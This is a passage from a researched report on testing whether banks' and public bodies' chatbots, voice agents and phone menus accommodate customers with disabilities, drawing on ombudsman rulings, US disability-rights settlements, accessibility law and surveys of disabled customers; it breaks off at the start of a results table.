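# Evaluating whether AI assistants accommodate users with disabilities

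## What accommodation means when a machine answers the customer

A customer-facing assistant is an automated system that answers a company's or public body's customers by text or voice. Banks adopted these systems early. According to *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots, and an estimated 37% of the US population had interacted with a bank's chatbot in 2022. Customers with disabilities encounter the same assistants as everyone else, and some cannot get help through them.

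An access need is whatever a person requires to use a service, such as text instead of speech or more time to answer. An accommodation is a change in how the company provides the service so that they can use it. Evaluating an assistant for accommodation means finding out whether a customer with an access need can still finish what they came to do, and how much harder it is for them than for other customers.

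Suppose a customer who cannot speak wants to dispute a card payment. The bank's assistant replies that the disputes team takes claims by phone, and gives a number.

*DRN-5715465*, a 2025 decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, the UK body that settles complaints against financial firms, concerns a Barclaycard customer, Mr P, who had bought a stand-up desk that stuck in the raised position. A throat operation then left him unable to speak for several weeks. He told Barclaycard so in August 2024, but it kept asking him to call through September and October. It also told him that it could deal with him fully by email only after he had spoken to someone on the phone to set up secure messaging. The ombudsman ordered a refund of £1,157.90 and £500 for distress and inconvenience. The bank's own procedure caused the problem, not an AI system, but an assistant that followed the same procedure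 would have given Mr P the same answer.

### Kinds of assistant

A phone menu, which the industry calls interactive voice response, plays recorded prompts and routes the call based on the keys a caller presses or the few words it can recognize. It can repeat a prompt, and it can accept a key press instead of speech if its designers allowed for that. The caller cannot change the wording or order of the prompts.

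A scripted chatbot does much the same job in writing. The CFPB describes these systems as running on a decision tree or a list of keywords, with each choice or keyword triggering a preset reply. The chatbot can change only which preset reply it sends next. A customer who types that they can't use the phone may well get the phone number back because the chatbot matched the word "phone".

A language-model chatbot composes its replies, so it has far more room to adapt them. It can write shorter sentences, ask for one thing at a time, leave out a table that would be tiresome to listen to, and keep accommodating a need the customer mentioned ten messages earlier. But it can act only through the systems the company has connected it to, so a chatbot that replies considerately may still be unable to open a dispute.

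A voice agent holds a spoken conversation, usually by phone. Many combine a speech recogniser, a language model and a synthetic voice. These agents can slow down, repeat themselves, read a card number back, or wait longer before treating a silence as the end of the caller's turn. But a customer who cannot speak needs to switch to text, which is possible only if the company has built that option.

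Voice assistants do not all use language models. U.S. Bank's Smart Assistant, which the bank launched in 2020, responded mainly to speech but also accepted typing, and the CFPB classed it as a simple rule-based system.

### The technologies customers bring with them

Many disabled customers reach an assistant through assistive technology, meaning equipment or software that they use to perceive, communicate or operate things. The assistant's designers may never have tested their product with that technology.

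A screen reader turns what is on a screen into speech or braille. It moves through a page piece by piece and depends on the labels in the page's code. Chat windows are awkward for it because new text appears while the user is somewhere else on the page. Unless the code marks the new message to be announced, the user has no sign that a reply has come.

Live captions show speech as text for people who are deaf or hard of hearing. They lag a little behind the voice, so people reading them answer a little late.

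Some people who do not speak use a communication device. They type words or pick symbols by touch, with a switch or by eye movement, and the device says them in a synthetic voice. Composing a sentence this way takes much longer than saying it, so a voice agent that gives callers a few seconds to answer can interrupt them repeatedly. A speech recogniser designed for human voices also has to handle a synthetic one.

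A relay service puts an operator between a deaf or speech-disabled person and the other party to a phone call. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, lists three ways of using the British service, Relay UK: type and read, speak and read, and type and listen, which is for people with speech difficulties. The customer in the example would type the details of the dispute, the operator would read them aloud to the bank, and the customer would listen to the answer. The service is free and relay calls cost no more than ordinary ones, but they take longer, so disabled users are entitled to a special tariff to compensate.

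In the United States, the go-between need not be a person. FCC (2024), a Federal Communications Commission page, lists automatic speech recognition among the authorised intermediaries. In its proposal *Internet-Based Telecommunications Relay Service Modernization* (2026), the FCC asks for comment on speech recognition and synthetic speech in the internet-based text relay service. If the FCC adopts the proposal, a person who types could be talking through one machine to another, and either machine could get a name or an amount wrong.

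### Accessibility, accommodation and the equivalent alternative

The standard statement of the difference between accessibility and accommodation is in the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment no. 2 (2014), Article 9, Accessibility* (2014): "Accessibility is related to groups, whereas reasonable accommodation is related to individuals." A provider should build in accessibility before anybody asks for it, and make accommodations when a particular person needs them in a particular situation. On the committee's reading, burden never excuses a lack of accessibility, but a provider need not make an accommodation that would impose an undue burden. People need both because no standard covers everyone's needs. For example, a blind person who does not read braille cannot use a braille sign, however well it meets the standard.

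In the running example, a chat window that works with a screen reader is accessibility. Letting this one customer make the claim in chat, when disputes normally go by phone, is accommodation. Taking everyone's disputes in chat would be accessibility again, and it would be best for the customer, who would never have to mention a disability. Accommodation matters for the needs that accessibility doesn't meet, and it depends on the system detecting a need that the customer may mention halfway through a sentence about something else.

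An assistant that offers only text will not accommodate every customer with a disability, because some need to speak instead. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5327596*, from 2025, concerns a TSB customer with dyslexia and anxiety who wanted to phone the disputes team but could reach it only by email. The ombudsman did not uphold his complaint, because TSB's general phone staff could fill in the dispute form for him, pass information on and give him updates.

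Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a voluntary national standard, defines an equivalent alternative as one of "equivalent availability, timeliness, cost and convenience to the person with a disability". The final phrase matters because an alternative route that looks convenient to the company may be inconvenient for the customer.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5088963* (2024) gives a good example of the gap. TSB's fraud checks had blocked a customer's payment for medical equipment, and the bank wanted him to call. He had telephobia, a condition in which using the phone brought on distressing physical symptoms, and he repeatedly said so in the online chat. TSB offered two alternatives. He could visit a branch, but the only one within reach was a pop-up some miles away that opened once a week, and the weather was exceptionally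 bad. Or someone he trusted could speak for him, which still required a phone call first. In the end he took a sedative and rang. Under the Canadian definition, the branch option fails on availability, timeliness and convenience. The ombudsman thought TSB should have considered Relay UK, and awarded £500. TSB objected that the relay service is typically for customers with hearing problems. Ofcom's page gives this some support, since it describes a service for people with hearing or speech difficulties, but the ombudsman took a more flexible view.

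Relay is not automatically equivalent either. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4699068* (2024), a Santander customer with a speech impediment was disputing a £70 payment. The disputes team did not use chat. Santander posted him the forms twice, gave him an upload link in chat and by email, and offered him text relay, which he declined. The ombudsman found that he suffered no detriment, largely because the card scheme required evidence from any customer and he had none to send. That seems a fair result on the facts, but the test is looser than the Canadian one. A relay call costs the same as an ordinary call but takes longer, so a strict assessor could find Santander's offer less than equivalent and still think the bank had behaved decently.

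People can look at the same facts and disagree about whether a customer was accommodated. In Mr P's case, an investigator at the Ombudsman Service first sided with Barclaycard because he had an online claim form, a page for uploading documents and extra time, and had managed to use them. The ombudsman overruled that view. The form did not do everything a call does. Mr P also complained that the bank had never made clear what evidence it wanted, which a caller could have asked about but a form that only collects files gave him no way to do.

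### Interface, recognition and conduct

A service can fail a disabled customer in its interface, its recognition of what the customer says, or its conduct of the conversation. The interface is everything the customer must use, such as the chat window, the phone line or the time limit on a reply. Recognition covers whether the system correctly identifies the customer's words, what they are asking for and any access need they have. Conduct covers what the assistant does next, including which options it offers, whether it makes the customer explain twice, and whether and how it hands over to staff.

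The bank in the running example may well have an excellent chat window. Suppose the customer opens it without trouble and types that they cannot speak and want to dispute a payment. The assistant identifies both facts correctly but gives out the phone number, which leaves the customer stuck. Neither a check of the window nor a test of comprehension would find this failure.

In *DRN-4023588*, a 2023 Financial Ombudsman Service decision, a Lloyds customer who cannot speak on the phone used online chat to cancel a subscription payment. The virtual assistant passed him to a human adviser, who understood the request but could not see his full card number and told him to call, despite having access to a record of his need. Later that day, a second adviser explained how to cancel the payment in the mobile banking app, so a suitable route had been available all along. Lloyds had paid him £10 for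 the system problem, and the ombudsman added £30 for the request to call. The case also shows that a human handoff, the transfer from an automated system to staff, can leave a customer's need unmet, although it is easy to count as a success as soon as it happens.

An assistant instructed to accommodate customers still can't help those it fails to understand. The CFPB warned that some chatbots may recognise a dispute only if the customer uses specific words or syntax, so a customer who describes the problem in their own way never starts the process. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), a guide that preceded the Canadian standard, cautions that speech recognition works less well for people whose speech is very different from the training data, and advises organisations to offer alternatives. An assistant can also misread a stated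 access need. It might take "I can't talk" to mean that the customer is busy, and offer to call back later.

An inaccessible interface can prevent disabled customers from using a chatbot that would otherwise help them. For example, a blind customer may be unable to send a message if the send button has no label that a screen reader can announce.

Ombudsman decisions establish that a chat window can work and a request can be understood while the customer still faces a demand they cannot meet. They are thin evidence for anything more, because each one starts from a single person who was annoyed enough to complain, and together they don't show how common these failures are.

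### Testing a model and testing a service

An evaluation of a model scores its responses to set inputs. An evaluation of a deployed service tests the model together with the operator's instructions, tools and transfer rules, any of which can change the result.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes the same point about agents, meaning models that act through tools: a test of an agent is a test of the model and the surrounding software working together. Suppose two banks use the same model. The first instructs it to send every dispute to the phone line, while the second gives it a tool that opens a dispute from the chat. A customer who cannot speak can open a dispute only at the second bank.

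A service can get a poor result even when its model isn't at fault, so a good result for a model is weak evidence of how well any particular bank accommodates its customers. A model test can isolate how the model behaves within its limits. If the model has been told only that disputes are handled by phone, the test can show whether it just repeats the number or mentions text relay and offers to pass the customer to a person who can take the claim in writing.

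A service test has to check what happened after the conversation. Anthropic's guide separates the record of a conversation from its outcome. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the test should check whether the reservation is in the database. One complainant told the CFPB about two chats that could each have passed for good service in a transcript. In the first, the service promised to open a dispute. In the second, a week later, it admitted that nobody had done so and promised again. The complainant said there was still no dispute on the account 48 hours later.

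Some limits on accommodation come from outside the model. In *DRN-5403408* (Wood, 2025), an MBNA customer who finds phone calls difficult had asked by live chat for the company to unblock a card. MBNA insisted on a call because it considered a call more secure. Wood, the ombudsman, weighed that against the customer's need and found £75 a fair apology. A better chatbot would not have helped that customer unless MBNA changed its rule or gave the chat an identity check that the company trusted.

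## What enforcement cases show about failures in customer service

Several laws limit how far a company such as MBNA can insist on a procedure that a disabled customer cannot follow. Most of these laws predate language models, and regulators have used them mainly against companies whose staff turned callers away or whose machines disabled people could not use. The settlements and judgments often describe the rule or practice that caused the problem.

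### What the law requires in late 2026

The main US law is the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). Title II covers state and local governments, and Title III covers businesses that serve the public.

The Act's duty of effective communication requires a business to communicate with disabled people as well as it does with everyone else. That can involve hiring an interpreter, accepting a relay call or sending a document that a screen reader can handle. The regulation, as set out in the Ninth Circuit's *Vargas v. Quest Diagnostics Clinical Laboratories, Inc* (2025), also requires the help to be timely and to protect the person's privacy and independence. Help does not meet that requirement if a customer has to give a neighbour their banking password to get it.

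The Justice Department described the duty of reasonable modification when it announced a 2013 settlement. A business must modify its policies, practices and procedures when disabled people need the change for equal access, unless the change would fundamentally alter what the business provides. Accepting a card dispute in writing from the customer who cannot speak would be such a modification, and it seems unlikely to fundamentally alter banking.

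An organization that buys its chatbot from a supplier still has these duties. LFLegal's *Legal Update* (2021), a commentary on US disability law with entries into 2022, quotes the rule that a public body may not discriminate "directly or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements" and notes that the regulations for private businesses use the same words.

How far Title III of the ADA applies online depends on the court. *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026* (Nakata, 2026) describes two rulings from that month. A federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed a claim against GoDaddy, a web hosting company, because the company has no physical place that customers visit. A Florida judge held that a shop's website can violate the ADA when it is a barrier to the goods in the shop's physical stores. A bank with branches seems to be covered under either ruling, but an app-only bank might not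 be covered in Pennsylvania.

In April 2024, the Justice Department adopted a more specific rule for state and local governments, requiring their websites and mobile apps to conform to the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the standard that most assessors use to judge web accessibility. The department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved the deadlines back by a year, to 26 April 2027 for governments with populations of 50,000 or more and 26 April 2028 for smaller ones and special districts. Those dates still stood on 28 November, when Nordqvist (2026) noted in *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software* that the rule also covers content that governments provide through vendor contracts. The deadlines may move again, since the department's August 2026 regulatory agenda, according to Nakata,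 still included a plan to consider a further extension and then to ask whether some provisions could be "less burdensome".

The rule would apply to a city's chat window. But a city could meet every WCAG criterion and still run an assistant that sends deaf residents to a voice line. A resident who objected would have to rely on the older duty of effective communication.

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments when a practice, a physical feature or the lack of an aid puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. The Act defines "substantial" as more than minor or trivial. The duty is anticipatory, so providers must consider disabled customers before any particular one turns up. That makes it partly a duty of accessibility in the UN committee's sense, even though its name suggests accommodation. Customers enforce it by suing. The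 Financial Ombudsman Service takes the Act into account when deciding what is fair, but only a court can rule that a firm broke it.

The European Accessibility Act is a directive, so it applies through each member state's own law. New products and services have had to comply since 28 June 2025. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act*, a law firm's briefing, lists consumer banking, online shopping, transport booking and self-service terminals among the areas that EU accessibility law covers. The Act's performance criteria, set out in *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), include use without vision, without hearing, with limited cognition and without "vocal capability". A bank that takes disputes only by voice call would struggle to meet the last criterion.

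The EU AI Act is the only law discussed here that is specifically about AI, and its accessibility clause will apply to few customer-facing assistants. Article 16(l) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them comply with the EU's existing accessibility directives. As Hogan Lovells notes, the Act sets no technical accessibility standard of its own. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging eligibility for public benefits, scoring creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance, but not answering questions about a bill. The European Commission also does not consider a tool high-risk if it suggests support services to people and pre-fills their applications, because it does not evaluate eligibility. However, someone who can't operate that tool may never apply.

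The clause does not apply to anything yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the postponement partly to late technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The Act's transparency duties, which include telling people they are dealing with an AI system, have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), another law firm's briefing.

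### Companies that refused relay calls

The ombudsman in the TSB case thought the bank should have considered a relay service for its customer with telephobia. Several US companies have turned away customers who were using one.

In the largest case, the Justice Department announced a settlement with Wells Fargo in 2011 over numerous complaints from people who were deaf, hard of hearing or had speech disabilities. They alleged that the bank would not do business with them through a relay service and instead directed them to a line for TTYs, which are telephones that send and receive typed text. They said the line asked callers to leave messages that nobody answered.

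Wells Fargo may well have refused relay calls because of fraud controls, since a relay operator is a stranger reading out somebody else's account details. The department did not give a reason, but the settlement required the bank to drop special security provisions for relay calls and verify those callers in the same way as everyone else. The bank also had to staff its TTY lines to the same standard as its other phone lines, open a free complaint line, hire a national ADA coordinator and train its staff. It agreed to pay up to $16 million to the people harmed, a $55,000 civil penalty and $1 million in charitable donations. The $16 million was the limit for a claims process, so we can't tell from it how many customers the bank had turned away.

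Thomas Perez, who headed the department's Civil Rights Division, said at the time that it knew of major financial institutions other than Wells Fargo that were refusing relay calls. He did not name them or say how many there were.

Peroutka and Peroutka, a debt collection law firm in Maryland, refused calls through a video relay service, in which an operator interprets between sign language and speech. According to two complaints that the Justice Department resolved in 2013, employees hung up on one deaf caller and told the other to call back at a set time, when a manager would be in. So at least one caller faced something like a rule that only a manager could handle such calls. The firm agreed to pay the two complainants $30,000, revise its policies to accept video relay calls, and train its employees.

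The Justice Department's *U.S. Attorney's Office Settles Americans With Disabilities Act Case* describes a smaller case, against Abe's of Maine, an electronics store in New Jersey. Prosecutors went beyond reporting an allegation and determined that the store had violated the ADA by refusing multiple relay calls from a deaf customer. The 2015 settlement required the store to accept relay calls, train staff, pay a $1,000 penalty and tell its employees in writing that it was willing to accept relay calls. The written notice suggests that employees had not been told this before.

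The Justice Department's *U.S. Attorney's Office Settles Americans with Disabilities Act Investigation*, from October 2024, describes the same problem at a utility. Aqua supplies water and wastewater services to more than 3 million people in eight states. A customer who does not speak phoned several times through a relay service about a billing problem. He alleged that the representatives hung up on him each time, so he could not resolve the problem promptly. Nothing in the department's account suggests that the company had a rule against relay calls. Staff may not have recognised the calls, which begin with an unfamiliar voice and have long pauses. Aqua agreed to appoint an ADA coordinator, publish a policy on effective communication, set up a phone number and an email address for complaints about access to the line, and pay the customer an undisclosed sum.

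The Justice Department's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Training on New Companywide Policy*, from 2023, describes another case against the bank, this one involving a caregiver rather than a relay service. A Colorado customer who has difficulty hearing and speaking on the phone asked her caregiver to pass information between her and the bank, partly to deal with fraudulent charges on her credit card. She alleged that the bank would not let the caregiver help. She had to go to branches in person in the summer and autumn of 2020, during the pandemic. The bank paid her $10,000 and changed its companywide policy to make clear that a companion may help a customer communicate. It also agreed to train its call centre staff and to contact other customers who had made similar complaints.

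The terms that the department announced in 2011 covered relay operators at length but did not mention relatives or carers who do the same job informally. Nine years later, according to this customer, the bank was refusing that kind of help. A company that instructs an assistant to accept relay calls could make the same mistake, because the instruction doesn't cover customers who use other kinds of help.

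Settlements are weak proof of what happened in any single case. Companies usually settle without admitting anything, and in the Aqua case prosecutors stated that the claims were only allegations and that no one had determined liability. A company may also settle because it is cheaper than fighting the claim. But the customers' accounts are very similar, even though they come from unconnected people who dealt with a bank, a law firm, a shop and a water company over more than a decade. This is good evidence that this kind of failure is real. The cases don't show how often it happens, since a customer has to know the law and be persistent before a case exists.

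### The check-in kiosks at Quest Diagnostics

In those cases, employees turned callers away. Quest Diagnostics, which takes blood and urine samples for medical tests, replaced its front desk with a touchscreen kiosk that blind patients could not use without help. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Vargas v. Quest Diagnostics Clinical Laboratories, Inc*, a lawsuit over the kiosks began in September 2019 and became a class action covering legally blind people who had visited Quest centres where the kiosk was the main way to check in.

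The Justice Department's *Julian Vargas and American Council of the Blind v. Quest Diagnostics* summarises the government's position in the case, which is that the duty of effective communication extends to services a business offers electronically, such as through self-service kiosks. That reasoning could easily extend to chatbots.

After a trial in November 2022, Judge Dolly Gee ruled in September 2023 that Quest had violated the ADA with its check-in kiosks. Julian Vargas, the lead plaintiff, received $4,000 in damages under California law. Before the ruling, Quest had added a feature that started audio instructions when a patient swiped the screen with three fingers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judge found no violation on Vargas's second visit, when the feature was in place. *Quest Judgment* (2023) therefore limits the violation to patients who could not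 use the kiosks because the feature was missing or improperly installed. It orders Quest to make reasonable efforts to provide the feature on every kiosk that is the main way to check in.

Both sides appealed, and on 27 February 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling in full. Quest argued that the judge had demanded an identical experience for blind patients and that the law requires only a comparable one. The appeals judges replied that the problem was more basic, because Vargas had no way to tell the staff "that he had arrived at all". Employees were generally not in the check-in area, and when nobody was there, blind patients usually had no other way to ask for help.

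Quest also argued that the new feature had made the case pointless. The argument failed partly because an expert had visited 24 centres with the feature and reported technical difficulties at every one, many of which prevented check-in. This evidence is the closest thing in the record to a test of a deployed service, because the expert tried the feature in the centres that customers use.

The plaintiffs had sought a broader order, but the court required only a reliable way to summon staff quickly and easily. On that reading, a company may keep a machine that some customers cannot use if it gives them a dependable way to get served without it. The Canadian standard would be harder to meet because it requires an equivalent alternative that is just as timely and convenient. The court's ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

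Vargas was a plaintiff in a parallel case against Labcorp, a rival testing company. According to the appeals court's account of that visit, reproduced in Labcorp's filing to the US Supreme Court (Labcorp, 2024), he had to wait until an employee noticed him, so he could not hold his place in the queue as sighted patients could. He also could not use the kiosk to change his account information privately. The Supreme Court took up a question about who may belong to such a class, but dismissed the case in June 2025 without answering it.

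### The order against accessiBe

A company that wants to avoid such cases can buy software marketed as a way to make its website accessible. accessiBe sold a website plug-in called accessWidget and claimed that it could make any site conform to WCAG. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business claims, alleged that this claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated. It also alleged that accessiBe had misrepresented articles and reviews as independent opinions and failed to disclose its connections with the reviewers.

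The final order, later in 2025, requires accessiBe to pay $1 million and bars it from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any website conform to WCAG or keep it conforming. This too was a consent order, so no court weighed the allegations. The order is about advertising, and the commission's account of it does not describe what happened to disabled visitors on sites that used the plug-in.

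The *ADA Website Compliance Lawsuit Tracker* (2025) from UsableNet, which sells accessibility services, counted 101 defendants in August 2025 that were using an accessibility widget when they were sued. The figure shows that buying a widget is poor protection against a lawsuit, but not that the widgets caused the barriers.

Some settlements have required better evidence than a vendor's assurance. LFLegal describes a January 2022 settlement in which the supermarket chain Kroger agreed to fix its online vaccine registration. Kroger had to run automated checks and have the site tested by a group that included blind people, people with low vision and people who have difficulty using a mouse.

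### Cases about chatbots and voice agents

None of these cases depends on what a chatbot or voice agent did. The Justice Department's *Disability Rights Cases*, a list of actions from August 2024 to January 2025, also includes no such case, and none about an automated benefits system. Its entries concern prisons, a polling place, gyms, apartment buildings and a school that turned away a child with epilepsy. The list covers about five months at one agency, so it doesn't show how many such cases exist elsewhere.

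In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a discrimination complaint in Colorado against the software company Intuit and against HireVue, whose platform Intuit used for automated video interviews. It acted for a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit and wanted a promotion. According to the complaint, she asked for human captioning in the interview, Intuit refused, and she did not get the job. Both companies rejected the accusation. LFLegal notes that the US Justice Department and another agency had issued guidance on disability discrimination by AI hiring tools in May 2022.

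In both the Colorado complaint and the case of the Barclaycard customer who could not speak, people made the decision that shut the person out. In the Colorado complaint, an automated system created the need for an accommodation, and an employer declined to provide it. An assistant that handled accommodation requests by itself could both create the need and refuse to meet it. There seems to be no ruling yet on who would be legally responsible for that refusal, though the contractor rule suggests that the company would be.

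One reason to expect few enforcement cases about chatbots is that a disabled customer who can't get help from one will probably give up or phone the company instead. Neither produces a document that a lawyer or regulator could use, and the company holds the transcript of the chat.

### Lawsuits over websites

Private lawsuits over websites are much more common. UsableNet's *2025 Year End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* (2025) counted 3,195 in federal courts in 2025 and another 1,919 in the state courts of New York and California. The *October 2026 website accessibility lawsuit report* (2026), by Accessibility.com, counted 160 federal filings across 14 states that month. Accessibility.com reviewed 92 of the complaints, and 96% of them alleged that the site did not work with a screen reader. Plaintiffs who had sued before brought 97%, and one law firm filed 34%. Retailers were the defendants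 in 47%.

These numbers reflect how lawyers work more than how customers fare. According to Business Law Today's *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA*, most such cases settle early and few reach trial, because businesses have few defences and fighting typically costs far more than settling. Courts therefore rarely examine whether the barrier existed.

Suits that the same people file again and again can still reveal real failures. Someone who tries fifty websites with a screen reader and finds forty of them unusable has identified forty inaccessible websites, and companies pay test customers to do much the same. Courts disagree about whether such a person may sue. Nakata describes a New York case from August 2026 in which the judge concluded that a blind plaintiff was "merely a 'tester'" with no real intention of returning to a leather-goods site. In Florida the same month, a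 blind tester won against a clothing store, but by default judgment, meaning nobody contested the claims. Nakata asks how disabled people are to find out what a shop sells if they cannot search its website.

A larger problem is that these suits almost exclusively concern the interface. Unlabeled buttons show up in them because a blind person using a screen reader can find one in minutes on any public page. But when an assistant tells a customer who can't speak to call the disputes team, the failure won't show up in the suits, because only someone with a real account and a real dispute would encounter it. The number of suits therefore doesn't measure how often assistants' conduct fails customers, and a fall in filings would not mean that assistants were treating customers better.

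### Failures that a test could reproduce

Fewer of the cases involve a customer trying to get something done, but these are more informative. The same few failures recur in them, and each could happen to someone using an automated assistant.

One failure is refusing to deal with a helper. The relay operators and the Colorado caregiver were doing what the law allows, but staff treated them as a problem. An assistant told to discuss an account only with its holder could easily do the same when a message begins "I'm typing this for my mother, who is sitting next to me". The right response is not obvious, because fraudsters also claim to speak for other people. The 2011 Wells Fargo terms offer a workable standard, which is to verify every caller in the same way, however they communicate. By that standard, an assistant fails if it refuses the helper, adds security questions that other customers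 don't face, or waives the usual ones.

Another failure is a referral that leads nowhere. Wells Fargo sent callers to an unanswered message line, and Peroutka told a caller to come back when a manager was in. Like the handoff in the Lloyds case, each referral could look like help when it was made, so the test has to include what happens to the customer next.

Quest's patients had no way to say that they needed an accommodation. Phone menus can have the same defect if every option is a reason for calling and none is for reporting difficulty with the call itself. A voice agent can have it too if it won't continue until it receives a card number. A language-model chatbot should do better because a customer can type anything at any point, but it may not recognize that the customer needs an accommodation.

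Sometimes the company hangs up on the customer. Aqua's representatives allegedly did this several times to the same man. A voice agent could do it without anyone intending it if it mistook the silence while a relay operator types for the end of the call. This is the easiest of the failures in these cases to measure, because the call log shows which side disconnected and after how many seconds.

Some repairs do not last, as with Quest's three-finger swipe and Wells Fargo's 2011 settlement. An operator who adds a line about relay calls to an assistant's instructions has made a similar repair. One successful conversation the same afternoon is little evidence that the new instruction will work on the phone as well as in the app, or that it will still work after the supplier changes the model.

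## What surveys and test customers report about automated service

Surveys reach customers who gave up without taking a complaint to a court or an ombudsman. Researchers can also have test customers, or mystery shoppers, take the same problem to several companies. These testers are paid to use a service as an ordinary customer would and to score it.

The percentages from both surveys and test customers need careful interpretation, because several surveys included only disabled customers and the most complete test-customer study did not report whether any of its testers had a disability.

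### What disabled customers told researchers

Which?, a UK consumer organisation, surveyed 732 members of the Research Institute for Disabled Consumers' panel in July and August 2023. In *Disabled consumers being failed by shoddy customer service*, Which? reports that 65% of those who had used a chatbot did not think it was an accessible experience that catered to their needs. Of those who had phoned a customer service team in the past year, 43% felt the same about phoning.

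The question was broad enough that a customer whose screen reader could not find the send button and a customer whom the chatbot told to phone would both have answered no. Some of the stories that Which? collected are clearly of the second kind. One Halifax customer got no answer through live chat and had to phone, which they struggle to do because of a disability. A Legal & General customer explained their speech impairment in the company's chat, and the company then sent emails asking them to phone. The question was also asked in mid-2023, when most company chatbots were probably scripted, so the 65% is a poor guide to how a language-model chatbot treats customers in 2026.

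The UK government Disability Unit's *Accessibility of private sector products and services for disabled people* (July 2025) reports on a survey from September and October 2023. The survey asked 1,545 disabled people about barriers they had met in the previous 12 months, by sector and by stage of a purchase. Anyone who wanted to could respond, and there was no comparison group. Customer service after the purchase was one of the stages, with no separate entry for chatbots.

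Automated service does not stand out as the main problem there. In five of the eight sectors, the most common barrier was an inaccessible building or space. Inaccessible online services or equipment were the least common barrier, also in five sectors. Among people who had met barriers in retail, only 14% had met them when dealing with customer service. But in most sectors, respondents mainly went in person. In delivery services, which they mostly used online, the most common barrier was inaccessible company policies or ways of working (36%). That category would include a rule that customers must raise disputes by phone.

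In October 2025, Which? surveyed 2,235 people about banking, all with an impairment that limits their daily activities. *The accessibility gap* (Cavaglieri) reports that only 26% had told their bank about their disability. Many saw no point because they bank online, and others felt they had nobody to tell once their local branch had closed. An assistant that relies on a note in the customer's record would therefore miss about three in four of these customers, so it has to pick up the need from what they type. Averages can also mislead, since 9% of all respondents had difficulty with their bank's website, but 33% of those who learn differently, for example because of dyslexia, did.

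Surveys about recent contact miss people who have stopped making contact, so a phone line that drove away every caller with a stammer would get no bad ratings from them. When Stamma (2025), a UK charity for people who stammer, asked 356 of them about their latest call to a business, one in ten had not called any business within the past year.

### Surveys with a comparison group

Many customers without disabilities hate chatbots too, so a survey can show that disabled customers fare worse only if it asks both groups the same question. Opinium's poll for the Business Disability Forum, a membership organisation for employers, surveyed only disabled adults, 1,073 of them. According to THIIS's *Business Disability Forum research shows that disabled customers continue to experience barriers*, one in five said that they find it harder to get good customer service than someone without a disability,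 but they had to estimate what service other people get.

In 2023, Which? compared disabled respondents with its nationally representative survey, but only on general dissatisfaction. Among the disabled respondents, 48% were unhappy with how well the company had dealt with their issue and 51% with how long it took to reach someone who could help, both almost double the national figures. Which? gave no national figures for the chatbot and phone questions, so nobody can tell from this survey how much of the 65% is due to disability.

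Opinium surveyed 2,000 UK adults online in April 2026 for *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers* (2026), from the trade body The Payments Association. Among disabled adults, 14.6% said they had been unable to finish a banking or payment task because a digital or AI tool had failed them, compared with 11.4% of other adults.

That gap is small, and the sample can barely detect it. If about a quarter of the respondents were disabled, as in the UK population, the margin of error on the difference is roughly three and a half points either way, so the survey is compatible with no gap or one twice as large. Age probably hides part of the gap. Disabled adults are older on average, and failure was most common among people aged 18 to 34, at 18%, and fell to 6% among those aged 65 and over, who use these tools less. Comparing people of the same age might well show a wider gap.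 The question also covers much more than customer-facing assistants, since a failed fingerprint login would count.

The association's more dramatic headline figure is that vulnerable customers were more than three times as likely to leave a task incomplete (17% against 5%). But the association uses the definition of vulnerability set by the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which counts bereavement, job loss and poor finances as well as ill health. By that definition 59% of adults are vulnerable, so the threefold gap is not a finding about disability.

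These vulnerable customers' answers help explain why so few chatbot failures reach a regulator. Of those who had a task fail, 27% abandoned it and 14% relied on someone else to complete it. The improvement vulnerable customers requested most was easier access to a human, which 39% asked for, compared with 28% of other adults.

Disabled and non-disabled people differ less on that point in the United States. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American Foundation for the Blind, surveyed 1,070 AI users with disabilities and 665 AI users without disabilities between July and October 2025. If technical support required sensitive information such as an account number, 75% of the disabled respondents and 69% of the others would rather deal with a person. Without sensitive information, 55% of the whole sample preferred a person and 38% a chatbot. The survey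 measured the preferences of people who already use AI, not how well any company's chatbot works. The results suggest that many disabled customers would be unhappy if companies passed all of them to staff.

### Test customers at ten lenders

In May 2025, the Lending Standards Board, which oversaw voluntary standards for UK lenders until it closed that October, published *Customer outcomes in digital communication journeys* (2025). For this report, 190 test customers each contacted one of ten banks and lenders by webchat. ESA Retail carried out the work, according to Credit Connect's *Financial services providers' webchats are inconsistent in meeting customer needs* (2025).

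The testers played customers who had questions about their accounts or wanted help with money worries. They all filled in the same scoring matrix, which covered how easily they found the chat, how the conversation began, how well the firm picked up on their circumstances, and whether the replies and next steps were relevant. Some testers dealt only with a chatbot, while others reached a member of staff, which the Board calls live chat.

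Of those who dealt with a chatbot, 37% found it very unhelpful and another 22% unhelpful, or 59% in all. The gap between chatbots and staff was wide on everything to do with the customer's situation:

| What testers felt | Live chat | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
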